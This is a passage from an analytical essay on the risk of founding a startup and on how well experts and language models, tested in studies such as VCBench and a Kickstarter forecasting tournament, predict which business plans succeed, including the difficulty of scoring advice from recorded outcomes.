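Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, had reached a similar conclusion with older data. The founders they studied received $5.8 million on average, but almost three quarters got nothing. For a founder with a risk-aversion coefficient of two, the gamble was worth only slightly more than zero. Azevedo and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer data that include more failures. For someone who could earn $194,126 elsewhere, the value fell from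 Hall and Woodward's $200,000 to about minus $670,000, which means that person would pay to keep the job.

An investor can reasonably put money into the same startup. If one startup in fifty becomes an enormous success, and the outcomes are independent, an investor who backs a hundred has an 87% chance of owning part of at least one success, while the founder of any one of them has a 2% chance. The investor can therefore value each additional dollar much more equally than the founder can, so the investor's break-even probability stays close to the one calculated from dollar amounts alone.

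Venture contracts widen the gap between investors and founders. Investors usually have the right to be paid first and to receive extra shares if the company's value drops. Even among companies that were sold or went public, which most people would call successes, the founders as a group received nothing in 24% of cases. Investors also put their money in over several rounds and can decline the next one, while the founder has to keep working between rounds.

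A language model that predicts startup success well could be a good adviser to a fund and a poor one to the founder the fund backs. VCBench, for instance, scores models by what their errors would cost an investor. A founder with only one career to stake may need a higher chance of success than the investor does to justify going ahead, though a founder with a rich family may not.

What a cautious founder is left with after failing can matter more to them than the average payoff. Azevedo and colleagues simulated a tax on founders' paper gains that the government would refund if the gains later vanished. The average payoff fell from $7.2 million to $6.1 million, but the share of founders who ended up with something rose from 16% to 47%. The tax made more risk-averse founders better off and those with little or no risk aversion worse off, although the simulation left each company's prospects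 unchanged.

Hall and Woodward concluded in an earlier version of their paper that startups attract people who mind risk less, have more assets, prefer running a company to working for one, or are too optimistic about their product. The first three are sound reasons for a founder to have a low break-even probability. Excessive optimism is a mistake about *p*, and is the only one of the four that an adviser should try to correct.

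A liking for independence also belongs in *G* and *L*, but it isn't safe to assume that everyone has it. Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, estimated from the career histories of almost 7,000 American men that only 15% got a net benefit from self-employment beyond the money. Most would have needed substantial compensation to put up with it. The estimate also reflects practical drawbacks such as losing an employer's health insurance, so it does not mean that 85% disliked being their own boss.

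### A cheap trial that can be abandoned

Many plans allow a partial commitment, which the examples so far have left out. The cook with $50,000 could spend $4,000 of the $40,000 renting a truck at weekends, then decide whether to spend the rest.

Suppose such a trial would go well 80% of the time if the business were going to succeed, and 20% of the time if it were going to fail. She plans to continue only if the trial goes well.

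1. The chance of a good trial followed by success is 30% × 80%, or 24%. She ends with $250,000.
2. The chance of a good trial followed by failure is 70% × 20%, or 14%. She ends with $10,000.
3. In the remaining 62% of cases the trial goes badly, and she stops with $46,000.

A good trial raises her chance of success from 30% to 63%, which is enough for her to continue. If we count only her savings, as the table did, the trial lowers the break-even probability for the whole venture from 50% to 23%. Her initial 30% chance therefore makes the plan worth starting with a trial, though she should turn it down without one.

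But her chance of ending up with a successful truck falls from 30% to 24%, because a bad trial will sometimes put her off a business that would have worked. An evaluator who counted only successful businesses would conclude that advising her to try a weekend truck was worse than advising her to resign.

The benefit depends on her being willing to stop. If she would carry on whatever the trial's result, her break-even probability would return to 50%. Some of the Waterloo inventors kept spending money after the analysts advised them to stop.

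Economists have used the option to quit to explain why people go into business although the typical entrepreneur earns less than a similar employee. Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argues that earlier estimates of entrepreneurs' earnings were biased because they left out the value of being able to try an idea and give it up. Fortune's *payoff of failure* (2016) reports that Manso followed the earnings of more than 5,000 Americans between 1979 and 2012. Most of those who earned less as entrepreneurs returned to a salaried job within two years.

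Dillon and Stanton estimated how much the option to return to paid work is worth. In their data, 25% of the men who became self-employed had returned to paid work after one year, and 40% within five. They used these moves to estimate a model of how workers learn what they can earn on their own. In the model, an average 30-year-old who became self-employed could expect to earn 6.6% less over his lifetime than in paid work if he had to stay self-employed for the rest of his career, but 0.8% more if he could switch back whenever he liked.

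The gain of 0.8% is small and excludes startup costs. The difference of more than seven percentage points between the two cases is more useful, since it comes entirely from being able to quit. Most of the advantage disappears after age 50, when people have less time left to use what they have learned. The estimates cover only men and include many contractors and consultants, who can quit more cheaply than someone with a restaurant lease.

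Dillon and Stanton treat the uncertainty as mainly about the worker's own ability. They cite Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), who describe venture capitalists as experimenting with businesses and products, for the view that the idea itself may need testing. The distinction matters when advising someone after a failure. A cook who learns that her street has too few customers might try another street, but one who learns that she can't manage suppliers should probably go back to a kitchen job.

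What happens to people who fail is harder to establish. According to Fortune, Manso found that self-employment often leads to higher wages when people return to working for someone else. Dillon and Stanton report that the economists Manso and Daly both found higher lifetime earnings among people who had spent some time self-employed than among those who never had. Both compared workers with similar recorded characteristics. But in Dillon and Stanton's data, people who earn well in a job also tend to earn well when self-employed, so part of the difference may reflect ability that the records missed. Dillon and Stanton describe older research on whether self-employment raises later wages as mixed.

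The cook can reasonably assume that she will find paid work again if her truck fails, though it would be too much to tell her that the failure will help her career. For many people, being able to return to paid work is enough to lower the break-even probability considerably. Governments have sometimes made that return easier. Dillon and Stanton mention a study by Gottlieb and colleagues (2016) of an extension of maternity leave, which guaranteed that workers could return to their old jobs. The study found a moderate increase in the share of workers who became self-employed.

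### "It could pay off hugely"

A large enough *G* pushes the break-even probability close to zero, so an adviser could defend any endorsement by saying that the plan might pay off hugely. This defence is sometimes correct, since endorsing everything would have beaten the analysts' advice for inventors with a break-even probability below 3.6%. But those inventors would need to stand to gain more than 26 times what they could lose, and the adviser would have to show that this was true of the person asking.

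The defence most often goes wrong by multiplying the chance of one event by the payoff of another. In the data of Azevedo and colleagues, founders had a 16% chance of receiving anything, and the top 1% of those who did received at least $621 million. Multiplying 16% by $621 million gives an expected payoff of about $99 million, roughly 14 times the true average of $7.2 million. The chance of receiving $621 million or more was 1% of 16%, or about one in 600.

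An average payoff can be accurate and still depend on very few founders. Suppose a founder leaves the $367,212 job for the startup salary of $111,220 that Azevedo and colleagues assume, and stays for 7.4 years, the average life of the companies that had ended. Ignoring interest, the founder forgoes about $1.9 million. The average payoff among founders who received anything was $45.6 million, so the break-even probability is about 4%, well below the actual 16%. But half of those founders received less than $5.6 million. If every successful founder received exactly that amount, the break-even probability would be 34%, and founding would lose money on average. The financial case for founding therefore depends on a few enormous payoffs, and an adviser who relies on it should have some reason to think that this company could produce one.

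For a person with little to spare, the size of the prize soon stops mattering. Suppose the food truck had a 10% chance of succeeding instead of 30%, with the same $40,000 to lose and no trial. The cook with $500,000 would need a prize of about $560,000 to make it worthwhile. The cook with $50,000, counting only her savings, would need to end up with about $98 billion. If this second cook's coefficient of risk aversion were two, no prize would be enough.

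These results depend heavily on how people are assumed to value money, and nobody's preferences follow a logarithm up to $98 billion. The required prize would also be much smaller for someone with future wages to fall back on. Still, a person who could lose most of what she has should give far more weight to the chance of losing it than to the difference between a large prize and a gigantic one.

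Other long shots also compete for the same money. Someone with $40,000 can open a food truck, develop an invention or retrain, and each of these could conceivably pay off hugely. Because *G* and *L* are measured against the best alternative, that possibility alone is no reason to choose the truck.

An adviser who encourages a plan that will probably fail can make that judgment checkable by telling the person beforehand how large the payoff could be, how likely it is and what they would lose if the plan failed. A single failure would not refute a forecast of 5%. But if an adviser gave a thousand plans a 5% chance of a large payoff and only three achieved it, when about fifty should have, the adviser had been using the payoff as an excuse to encourage them.

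## How well experts and language models tell good plans from bad

To recommend a long shot responsibly, an adviser must tell a plan with a 5% chance of success from one with almost none. Researchers have tested analysts, mentors, competition judges and language models for this ability by comparing their verdicts with the plans' later outcomes. Some did well and some did no better than chance. Plans were especially hard to tell apart when someone had already screened them.

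### The Canadian analysts' skill and their optimism

The Waterloo analysts ranked ideas well from 1989 to 1993, with an ROC area of 0.81. To study how they did it, Åstebro and Koehler built a formula that predicted from the marks on individual cues whether the analysts would endorse an idea. With only ten cues, the formula reproduced 90% of their decisions and predicted market outcomes almost as accurately as they did (78.2% against 78.9% correct).

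The analysts rated each idea on cues such as profitability and development risk, and their skill seems to have been in those ratings. A formula could have weighed the ratings about as well as they did. The analysts endorsed 26 ideas that the formula would have rejected and rejected 30 that it would have endorsed. In both groups about one idea in ten succeeded, roughly the base rate.

A second formula, fitted to the outcomes themselves, used four cues and was right 80.5% of the time, so the analysts used their information nearly as well as a simple formula could. Åstebro and Koehler also mention experts who did worse, 51 experienced venture capitalists whom Zacharakis and Meyer tested in 2000. On average these investors were right in only 17% to 40% of their decisions, while a formula that imitated them was right in 60%.

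Analysts can rank ideas well and still misjudge their chances of success. Åstebro and Koehler argue that the analysts concentrated on the details of each case and neglected the base rate. An analyst would look through past reviews for a few similar ideas rather than check what share of all ideas had succeeded, and the program learned about outcomes mainly from newspaper clippings. Psychologists have found that people who judge this way overestimate the chance of rare outcomes, and that their forecasts tend to be too close to 0% or 100% when the evidence is weak. Åstebro and Koehler found both errors among the Waterloo analysts.

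Åstebro and Koehler's evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysts never stated a probability. The first formula gives the chance that the analysts would endorse an idea, and Åstebro and Koehler treated this as the analysts' own estimate that the idea would succeed. These figures have to average about 26%, the share of ideas the analysts endorsed, although only 11% succeeded. An analyst who knew every idea's exact chance of success and endorsed all those above 15% could therefore look far too optimistic by this method.

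The wording of the advice is better evidence of optimism. A C grade came with advice to go forward and expect modest returns, but the typical C idea that reached the market lost money.

The analysts may also have allowed too little for uncertainty. Åstebro and Koehler identified 201 ideas whose development or sales were especially hard to predict. About 4% of these succeeded, compared with 15% of the other 358. The analysts were more cautious about the uncertain ideas, but Åstebro and Koehler estimate that the analysts should have been much more cautious still. This estimate uses the same inferred probabilities, so the same doubt applies to it.

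Matching each grade to the past success rate of plans that received it would correct this kind of optimism, but it can't help an adviser who ranks plans no better than chance.

### Mentors who read a summary

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a free mentoring service for students, staff and alumni with business ideas. The service's staff write a short, standardized summary of each new idea and send it to all active mentors, on average more than 100 experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Without meeting the founders, each mentor says whether they would like to work with the venture.

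Scott, Shu and Lubynsky's *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (2015) counted how many mentors were interested in each of 652 ventures that joined a mentoring service between 2005 and 2012. The service did not tell founders how many mentors had shown interest, and it normally assigned two to four mentors regardless of how many had volunteered. Ventures that interested more mentors therefore got little extra help or encouragement that could itself have made them succeed.

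Of these ventures, 22.4% reached regular sales. Ventures that drew one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 3.8 percentage points more likely to get there, after adjusting for other recorded features. This difference is small. If each further standard deviation added the same amount, an average venture would need interest more than seven standard deviations above the mean to have an even chance. Mentors' interest could still help a founder decide whether to proceed if their break-even probability is around 25%.

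The mentors' interest predicted sales for ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but Scott and colleagues found no evidence that it did for consumer websites, business software or consumer products. The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, uses a different sample of 537 ventures and 251 experts and also finds skill only in those four fields.

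Most of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. Few mentors had such experience, so the interest of those who did is a noisy measure. Scott and colleagues suggest that the mentors' interest predicted success because it pooled many different opinions. If so, a founder who asks only one mentor would learn much less. The average mentor volunteered for fewer than 5% of the ventures, so a single mentor is close to an always-skeptical adviser.

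### Judges in a Nigerian competition

In 2011 the Nigerian competition YouWiN! offered young people grants averaging almost $50,000 to start or expand a business. It drew 23,844 applications. A first round cut these to 6,000, and 4,517 of those applicants submitted full business plans, averaging 13,000 words. Twenty trained judges, chosen by a Lagos business school and the accounting firm PwC, scored the anonymized plans out of 100, typically spending 30 to 45 minutes on each.

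McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, compared the scores with survey results from more than 2,100 of these applicants three years later. They analysed winners and losers separately because the grants helped businesses survive and grow. Among the losers, a higher score did not predict survival, employment, sales or profits, and all four relationships were slightly negative. Among the winners, the score predicted only employment, and that link faded once McKenzie and Sansone allowed for grant size.

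The judges saw large differences between plans, with losers' scores ranging from 2 to 73. The losers' later results also varied widely, so there was something to predict. One of the ten parts of the score, the mark for "ability to manage", had some predictive value. Losers who scored higher on it did better on all four outcomes, mainly because they were more likely to be running a business at all. The judges' mark for overall promise had no useful predictive value.

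McKenzie and Sansone also built simple models based on the applicant's age, gender, reasoning ability and type of business. These predicted the losers' results somewhat better than the judges did, but explained less than 15% of the differences in sales, profits or employment. Machine-learning methods that could draw on 566 facts about each applicant did about as well as the simple models. The best models typically found about 20% of the businesses that ended up in the top tenth, while picking at random would find 10%.

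When surveyed, 58% of the losers and 94% of the winners were running a business. An always-skeptical adviser would have been right about 42% of the losers and 6% of the winners. Beating that baseline on survival required no skill, since an adviser who endorsed everyone would have done it.

### The effect of earlier screening

The judges in Nigeria scored only people who had passed the first round, while the Waterloo analysts reviewed anyone who paid the fee. This could explain part of the difference in their results. The analysts typically gave a D to ideas with little novelty and an E to ones with obvious technical flaws. Such ideas are relatively easy to reject, and a first round would remove many of them.

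In a rough test using the first Canadian survey, the grades' ROC area falls from 0.81 for all ideas to about 0.70 for those graded A, B or C, so the analysts could still tell better ideas from worse ones within this group, though less well. In the second survey they no longer could, and the C ideas succeeded slightly more often than the B ideas (21% against 17%).

Experts may also be better at spotting a product that won't work than at predicting whether people will want it. That would fit the MIT mentors' success in technical fields and the Waterloo analysts' attention to technical flaws. This is a guess, since the three programs also differed in their applicants, definitions of success and time spent on each plan.

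### GPT-4o and 50 startups

*SSFF* (Wang, Ihlamur and Alican, 2024) reports an early, small test of a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each of 50 startups, the model was given a description of under 100 words and some information about the founders. Ten of the startups had succeeded, which in the underlying database meant a valuation above $500 million. GPT-4o identified all ten, but only 21% of the startups it endorsed had succeeded, which implies that it endorsed 47 of the 50.

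Wang and colleagues also built a system in which several copies of a model each analyzed one aspect of a startup, such as its market or product. The system added web searches and predictions from models trained on past startups, and its instructions included a warning that few startups succeed. The endorsement counts in the table are reconstructed from the published percentages.

| Adviser | Endorsed | Of which succeeded | Accuracy |
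|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 47 | 10 | 26% |
| Wang and colleagues' system with GPT-4o | 43 | 10 | 34% |
| Wang and colleagues' system with GPT-4o-mini | 33 | 9 | 50% |
| Always-encouraging | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Always-skeptical | 0 | 0 | 80% |

Wang and colleagues describe the third row as a 108% improvement because GPT-4o-mini alone was right only 24% of the time. The accuracy in that row is still 30 percentage points below what rejecting every startup would achieve. One of the system's components, a statistical model that used GPT-4o to extract facts about each startup, reached 80% accuracy in a separate test with the same share of successes. That only equals the always-skeptical adviser's accuracy, but the component, unlike the adviser, identified some successes (its F1 was 0.55).

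GPT-4o's perfect sensitivity is no evidence of skill. It rejected three startups, all of which failed, but three picked at random from the 50 would all have failed about half the time. The full system with GPT-4o-mini rejected 17, one of which succeeded. Random rejection would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so the system may have some skill, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the models gave founders' claims too much weight. That is plausible, but a model that answered yes for nearly every plan, whatever the founders claimed, would produce the same results.

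A model trained on outcomes can learn some information from founders' descriptions of their companies. In *A Fused Large Language Model for Predicting Startup Success*, Maarouf, Feuerriegel and Pröllochs (2024) trained a predictor on 20,172 company profiles from Crunchbase, a startup database. Using facts such as a company's age, industry and past funding, it reached a balanced accuracy of 72.0%, and adding the company's own description raised this to 74.3%. Both are well above the 50% that an adviser would score by giving every company the same verdict. However, the predictor was a specialized classifier, not a chatbot that someone could ask for advice.

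### Nine models and 9,000 founders

VCBench, a much larger test by Chen and colleagues, covers 9,000 American founders, most of whom started their companies between 2010 and 2018. A founder counts as successful if the company was sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than that amount. This was true of 810 founders (9%), so the always-skeptical adviser is right 91% of the time.

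The counts below are reconstructed from the precision and sensitivity that Chen and colleagues publish for each model on each sixth of the data. The larger counts are approximate because of rounding. The F0.5 scores are Chen and colleagues' own averages.

| Adviser | Endorsed | Of which succeeded | Accuracy | Sensitivity minus false-encouragement rate | F0.5 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
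| GPT-5 | 64 | 35 | **91.1%** | 0.04 | 0.16 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 | 24 | **91.1%** | 0.03 | 0.12 | **13.5** |
| o3 | 134 | 57 | 90.8% | 0.06 | 0.21 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 182 | 68 | 90.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 275 | 82 | 89.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 449 | 131 | 88.9% | 0.12 | **0.25** | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2,330 | 394 | 74% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,770 | 478 | 71% | **0.31** | 0.20 | 2.1 |
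| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4,440 | 560 | 54% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Always-skeptical | 0 | 0 | 91.0% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Always-encouraging | 9,000 | 810 | 9.0% | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |

Only GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were more accurate than the always-skeptical adviser, each judging six more of the 9,000 founders correctly. They did this by endorsing fewer than 1% of the founders, and a margin of six could easily be luck.

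The ranking depends heavily on which measure is used. DeepSeek-V3 ties for first on accuracy and has the highest likelihood ratio, but it comes last among the models on F0.5 and on sensitivity minus the false-encouragement rate. Its F0.5 is barely above that of an adviser who endorses every founder. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on sensitivity minus the false-encouragement rate, although it was wrong about more than a quarter of the founders.

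The best model depends on the chance of success a person needs to break even. In a group where 9% succeed, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest net benefit of the nine models for people who need a 10% chance. GPT-4o is best for those who need 20%, o3 for those who need 30% (narrowly ahead of GPT-5), and GPT-5 for those who need 40%. Most of the differences in the table come from how readily each model endorses founders, so the accuracy column is a poor guide to which model understands founders best.

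A model's readiness to endorse can vary widely between tests. GPT-4o endorsed 94% of the startups in Wang and colleagues' test but only 5% of the founders in VCBench, although both tests used a similar definition of success. The two tests gave it different information and may have worded the question differently. Anyone who claims that a model is too optimistic about startups should therefore report the prompt they used.

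If the likelihood ratios stayed the same at the real market's success rate of 1.9%, the models would lose their small lead over the baseline. GPT-5 would be right 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.1% for rejecting everyone, and about four in five of GPT-5's and DeepSeek-V3's endorsements would fail. Those endorsements would still be very valuable to someone who needs only a 10% chance of success, since they raise the odds more than tenfold.

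Chen and colleagues also compare the models with human investors. Of the startups that leading venture capital firms back at the earliest stages, 5.6% become successes of this size, as do 3.2% of those backed by the startup program Y Combinator. These rates are hard to compare with a model's because investors often help the companies they back and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, can choose only among the startups that come to them and accept their money.

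VCBench also tests judgments of people, not plans. Its profiles list the founder's industry, education, past jobs and earlier company sales, but not the new business idea. One sample profile describes a history graduate who had run a software company for six to nine years and sold a company for between $15 million and $50 million. Chen and colleagues attribute the models' unusually high precision in one part of the data to a concentration of founders with very large earlier successes. Betting on such people is reasonable, but it doesn't help a first-time founder who wants to know whether their idea is good.

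The test also reflects the interests of the people who built it. *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (Kumar, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists Vela Research as the affiliation of six of VCBench's ten authors. Two of those six also worked on Wang and colleagues' study, which gives their employer as Vela Partners, a venture capital firm in San Francisco. An investor looking for a few enormous successes has good reason to define success at $500 million, but a founder who would be happy with a $5 million company needs a different test.

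### Startups already on investors' lists

Language models have also struggled with startups that people had already screened. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on 259 startups that five venture capital funds had put on their watchlists in 2021. By September 2025, 25% of them had since raised a larger round of funding. The system, built on GPT-5-mini, collects facts about a startup, writes arguments for and against investing, criticizes and revises them, and then compares the strongest on each side.

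Bae and colleagues used half of the startups to choose the system's settings and the other half to test it. In the test, the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.24, about what a random ordering would score when 25% of startups succeed. They conclude that the system matches the precision of human investors, but the investors had backed only six of the 259 startups, and two of those six succeeded. Six is too few to show whether either the investors or the system had any skill.

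Here, as in Nigeria, somebody had already removed the weakest candidates, and a detailed review of the rest predicted little or nothing. A chatbot user may bring a plan that nobody has screened, so an adviser could still help by catching obvious flaws, even if it can't tell which of two sensible plans is better.

### A tournament on live Kickstarter campaigns

Models did much better in a test with unfinished campaigns. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested models and people on 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. They collected all the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before anyone could know the final totals. The models and people read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the money raised so far.

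Each model compared every pair of projects twice, with the order reversed the second time. It wrote an analysis of each pair and then chose the project it expected to raise more money. Csaszar and colleagues ranked the projects by number of wins and compared this ranking with the final totals. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted and actual rankings are the same, and 0 means they have no relationship.

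| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best of three investors with MBA training | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The best model clearly outperformed the managers. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and Csaszar and colleagues picked the best of some 20 models after seeing the results. The managers' score is also a poor measure of any individual manager's ability, because each manager judged only three pairs and the researchers combined everyone's answers into one ranking.

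Csaszar and colleagues also averaged the best investor's ranking with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but this lowered the correlation to 0.67. Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, tended to rank projects better, though Anthropic's Claude models came near the bottom despite strong results elsewhere.

The managers did surprisingly well when measured by how much money their top picks raised. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's five. However, one project raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's total. An evaluator who left it out of their five could have reached about 72% at most, so the managers' advantage may come down to one or two projects.

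Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other campaigns, using only models. The correlations were somewhat lower. The researchers point out that the second set was harder to rank, because 31% of the campaigns raised less than $100 and many totals were almost the same. The strongest models from the first test were again among the best, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The tournament is good evidence that some models could rank campaigns in late 2025. Using only a one-page summary, the models put 79% of pairs in the right order. That is comparable to the Waterloo analysts' ROC area of 0.81, which is also the probability of ordering a pair correctly. But the tasks differ, because the Kickstarter pairs include projects that raised almost equal amounts.

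The tournament is weaker evidence about advice, because every comparison had to have a winner and the models never had to decide whether a project was worth attempting. A model could rank all 30 projects perfectly and still tell every creator to go ahead, or every creator to stop. Neither policy has an equivalent in the tournament, where an adviser who saw no difference between projects would get half the pairs right.

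The amount raised is also an incomplete measure of success for the person raising the money. A campaign that raises $27,000 toward a $30,000 goal ranks above one that raises $12,000 toward a $10,000 goal, although only the second reaches its goal. Csaszar and colleagues chose the amount raised because the public decides it within weeks.

### Newer models and general forecasting

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and AI forecasting has improved quickly since. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting systems on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead was 20 points in spring 2025.

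The scores in VCBench and Wang and colleagues' study are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. But strong forecasting on Metaculus doesn't guarantee good judgment of business plans. Metaculus questions usually concern public events, which a forecaster can research, while a food truck's success depends heavily on the cook, her suppliers and her location. Metaculus forecasters also give probabilities, while a chatbot asked whether a plan is a good idea may give only an opinion, which nobody can check for calibration.

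## What recorded outcomes cannot show about advice

Researchers who test advisers on past plans usually count a yes as correct if the plan succeeded and a no as correct if it failed. This method can't score advice on plans that nobody tried, and it can mislead when luck or the advice itself helped to cause the outcome. A longer record helps with only some of these problems.

### Plans that nobody tried

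*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. If a model would have released someone the judge kept in jail, nobody can check whether the model was right.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls meeting the same problem while helping a small-loans company test a model against its loan officers. Repayment records showed which decision was right when the model rejected a loan that an officer had approved, but there were no records for loans that the model approved and an officer had refused, because those loans were never made. Such data can therefore test advice that is stricter than the original decisions, but not advice that is more generous.

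Suppose a venture fund backed 100 of 1,000 plans, and a model would have backed 150. The fund backed 60 of the model's choices, of which 12 succeeded, and refused the other 90. The model's precision is 8% if all 90 would have failed and 68% if all would have succeeded. D'Amour explains that the width of this range depends on how many cases the model would approve but the humans refused, so a larger sample with the same mix would not narrow it.

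One remedy, which Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. The evaluator starts with the cases that the most lenient person approved, has the model reject the riskiest until it is as strict as a typical colleague, and compares their failure rates. This works only if everyone received a similar mix of cases, and plans that even the most lenient person refused remain untested.

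Another remedy is to find the outcomes in a different data source. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used French administrative data, which include companies that venture capitalists did not back. They found that investors had funded some companies that predictably did badly and passed over others that predictably did well. Even these data leave out founders who gave up before forming a company, and some of the unfunded companies might have done better with venture funding.

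*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes an experiment that randomly assigns whether the human decision-maker sees an AI recommendation. In a trial on loan applications, both groups contain about the same share of people who would repay. If officers with the AI lend to five more good borrowers per hundred applications, they must also have turned away five fewer of them. The trial therefore measures the difference in wrongful refusals, although no refused applicant has a repayment record.

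The same trial can give only a range for an AI deciding alone, because the AI might approve people whom neither group of officers would have approved. The method also assumes that the outcome depends on the decision and not on how someone reached it. This assumption is reasonable for a loan, but a founder may work harder after hearing that an expert believes in the plan.

### When the advice changes the outcome

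Suppose 100 people ask an always-skeptical adviser about their plans, and 20 of the plans would succeed if tried. The adviser predicts that all 100 will fail, so its accuracy should be 80%. But half the people with good plans and half the people with bad ones take the advice and give up. Only 10 plans then succeed, and the adviser's measured accuracy rises to 90% because the record counts the 10 abandoned good plans as correct rejections. If everyone had given up, its measured accuracy would have been 100%.

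The next adviser may conclude from this record that only 10% of plans succeed, when the true rate is 20%. Someone who needs a 15% chance of success to break even should have tried, but the record seems to justify telling them to stop.

Advice that changes outcomes can also make an unskilled adviser appear skilled. Suppose an adviser endorses 50 of 100 plans by tossing a coin, and each half contains 10 plans that would succeed. Everyone with an endorsement goes ahead, and 10 succeed. Half of those without one give up, and five of the rest succeed. If abandoned plans count as failures, endorsed plans have succeeded at twice the rate of rejected ones, and the adviser's likelihood ratio is 1.4 instead of 1.

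Åstebro and Koehler worried that the Waterloo analysts' verdicts had affected which ideas reached the market. They relied on a 2004 study by Åstebro and Chen, which estimated the size of this effect after allowing for each idea's expected quality. It found that inventors' efforts depended mostly on quality, and that a review probably changed an inventor's own expectation of success only slightly. Åstebro and Koehler concluded that the bias was too small to undermine their results for most of the ideas. The 2004 study was not an experiment, so its estimate depends on how well it measured quality.

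A rougher check uses the inventors' behaviour. After advice to stop, 51% kept spending time and 29% kept spending money. The table shows how well the rejected ideas would have done if every inventor had carried on. This assumes that the inventors who did not keep spending gave up, and that their ideas would have succeeded as often as those of the inventors who carried on.

| Share that reached the market | 1989–1993 | 1994–2001 |
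|---|---|---|
| Endorsed ideas | 30.4% | 18.4% |
| Rejected ideas, as recorded | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Rejected ideas, if 51% of inventors carried on | 7.2% | 13.1% |
| Rejected ideas, if 29% of inventors carried on | 12.6% | 23.0% |

In the first survey, the endorsed ideas still succeed much more often under either assumption, so discouragement alone can't explain the analysts' success. In the second survey, the gap shrinks or disappears. The correction is probably too large, because inventors with better ideas had more reason to persist and some inventors with endorsed ideas must have given up too. But it leaves real doubt about whether the later analysts had much skill.

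An evaluator can avoid the problem by recording the advice without giving it, as the MIT mentoring service did with its counts of interested mentors. *Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2021) provides a larger test, using American competitions in which founders pitch new ventures to volunteer judges. The judges ranked every venture, but 53 of the 87 competitions told founders only whether they had won, so a low rank could not discourage the losers.

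The ranks in those competitions still predicted success. Across all 87, 24% of ventures later raised outside money, and the chance was 1.8 percentage points higher for a venture ranked higher by a tenth of the field. This was rarely because judges invested themselves, since Howell found only 95 cases in which a judge's firm had invested in one of the 4,328 ventures.

Howell compares ventures just above and just below the cutoff and estimates that winning raised the chance of outside funding by 7 to 12 percentage points. An evaluator who compared all winners with all losers would therefore credit the judges with some success that winning itself had caused.

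Withholding good advice obviously hurts the people who would have received it. Withholding advice is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether it helps, or when the adviser is a model that can assess a plan without a request from the plan's author.

### A good bet that loses

Even if everyone pursued their plans regardless of the advice, a single outcome would be weak evidence of whether a piece of advice was good. Suppose 80 plans each have a 5% chance of success, 20 each have a 30% chance, and an adviser knows which are which. A plan needs a 15% chance of success to break even, so the adviser endorses only the 20. On average, six of the endorsed plans and four of the rejected plans succeed.

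Judged by outcomes, this adviser is right about 82 plans, while an always-skeptical adviser would be right about 90. The adviser's sensitivity is only 60%, and the ROC area is 0.72. Nobody could have ranked the plans better with what was knowable beforehand, so an evaluator who expects an area close to 1 is expecting the adviser to predict luck. All 100 verdicts were still right for the people who received them.

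A single failure is especially weak evidence against an adviser who encourages long shots. An endorsed venture has a 70% chance of failing if the first group of Waterloo analysts endorsed it and an 89% chance if an adviser endorsed it at random, so one failure shifts the odds toward the random adviser by a factor of only 1.3. Ten failures in a row would be about 12 times as likely from the random adviser.

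Luck averages out over many plans only if the plans don't share it. If a recession closes most of the restaurants that opened in one city in one year, 500 failures may reflect one piece of bad luck. An evaluator can reduce this risk by drawing plans from several years and places, but the results will still show only the adviser's general skill, not whether a particular founder got good advice.

### Models that know how the story ended

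Unlike the Waterloo analysts, a language model can "predict" a company's success using training data that may include what happened to it. Removing the company's name may not be enough, because the plan itself can identify the company. Most people who follow technology would recognize Airbnb from a 2000s plan to rent strangers an air mattress in the founders' living room.

While building VCBench, Chen and colleagues tested how well two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, could identify 300 successful founders from their profiles. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web.

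| Version of the profiles | Identified with web search | Identified without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before anonymization | 77.0% | 17.2% |
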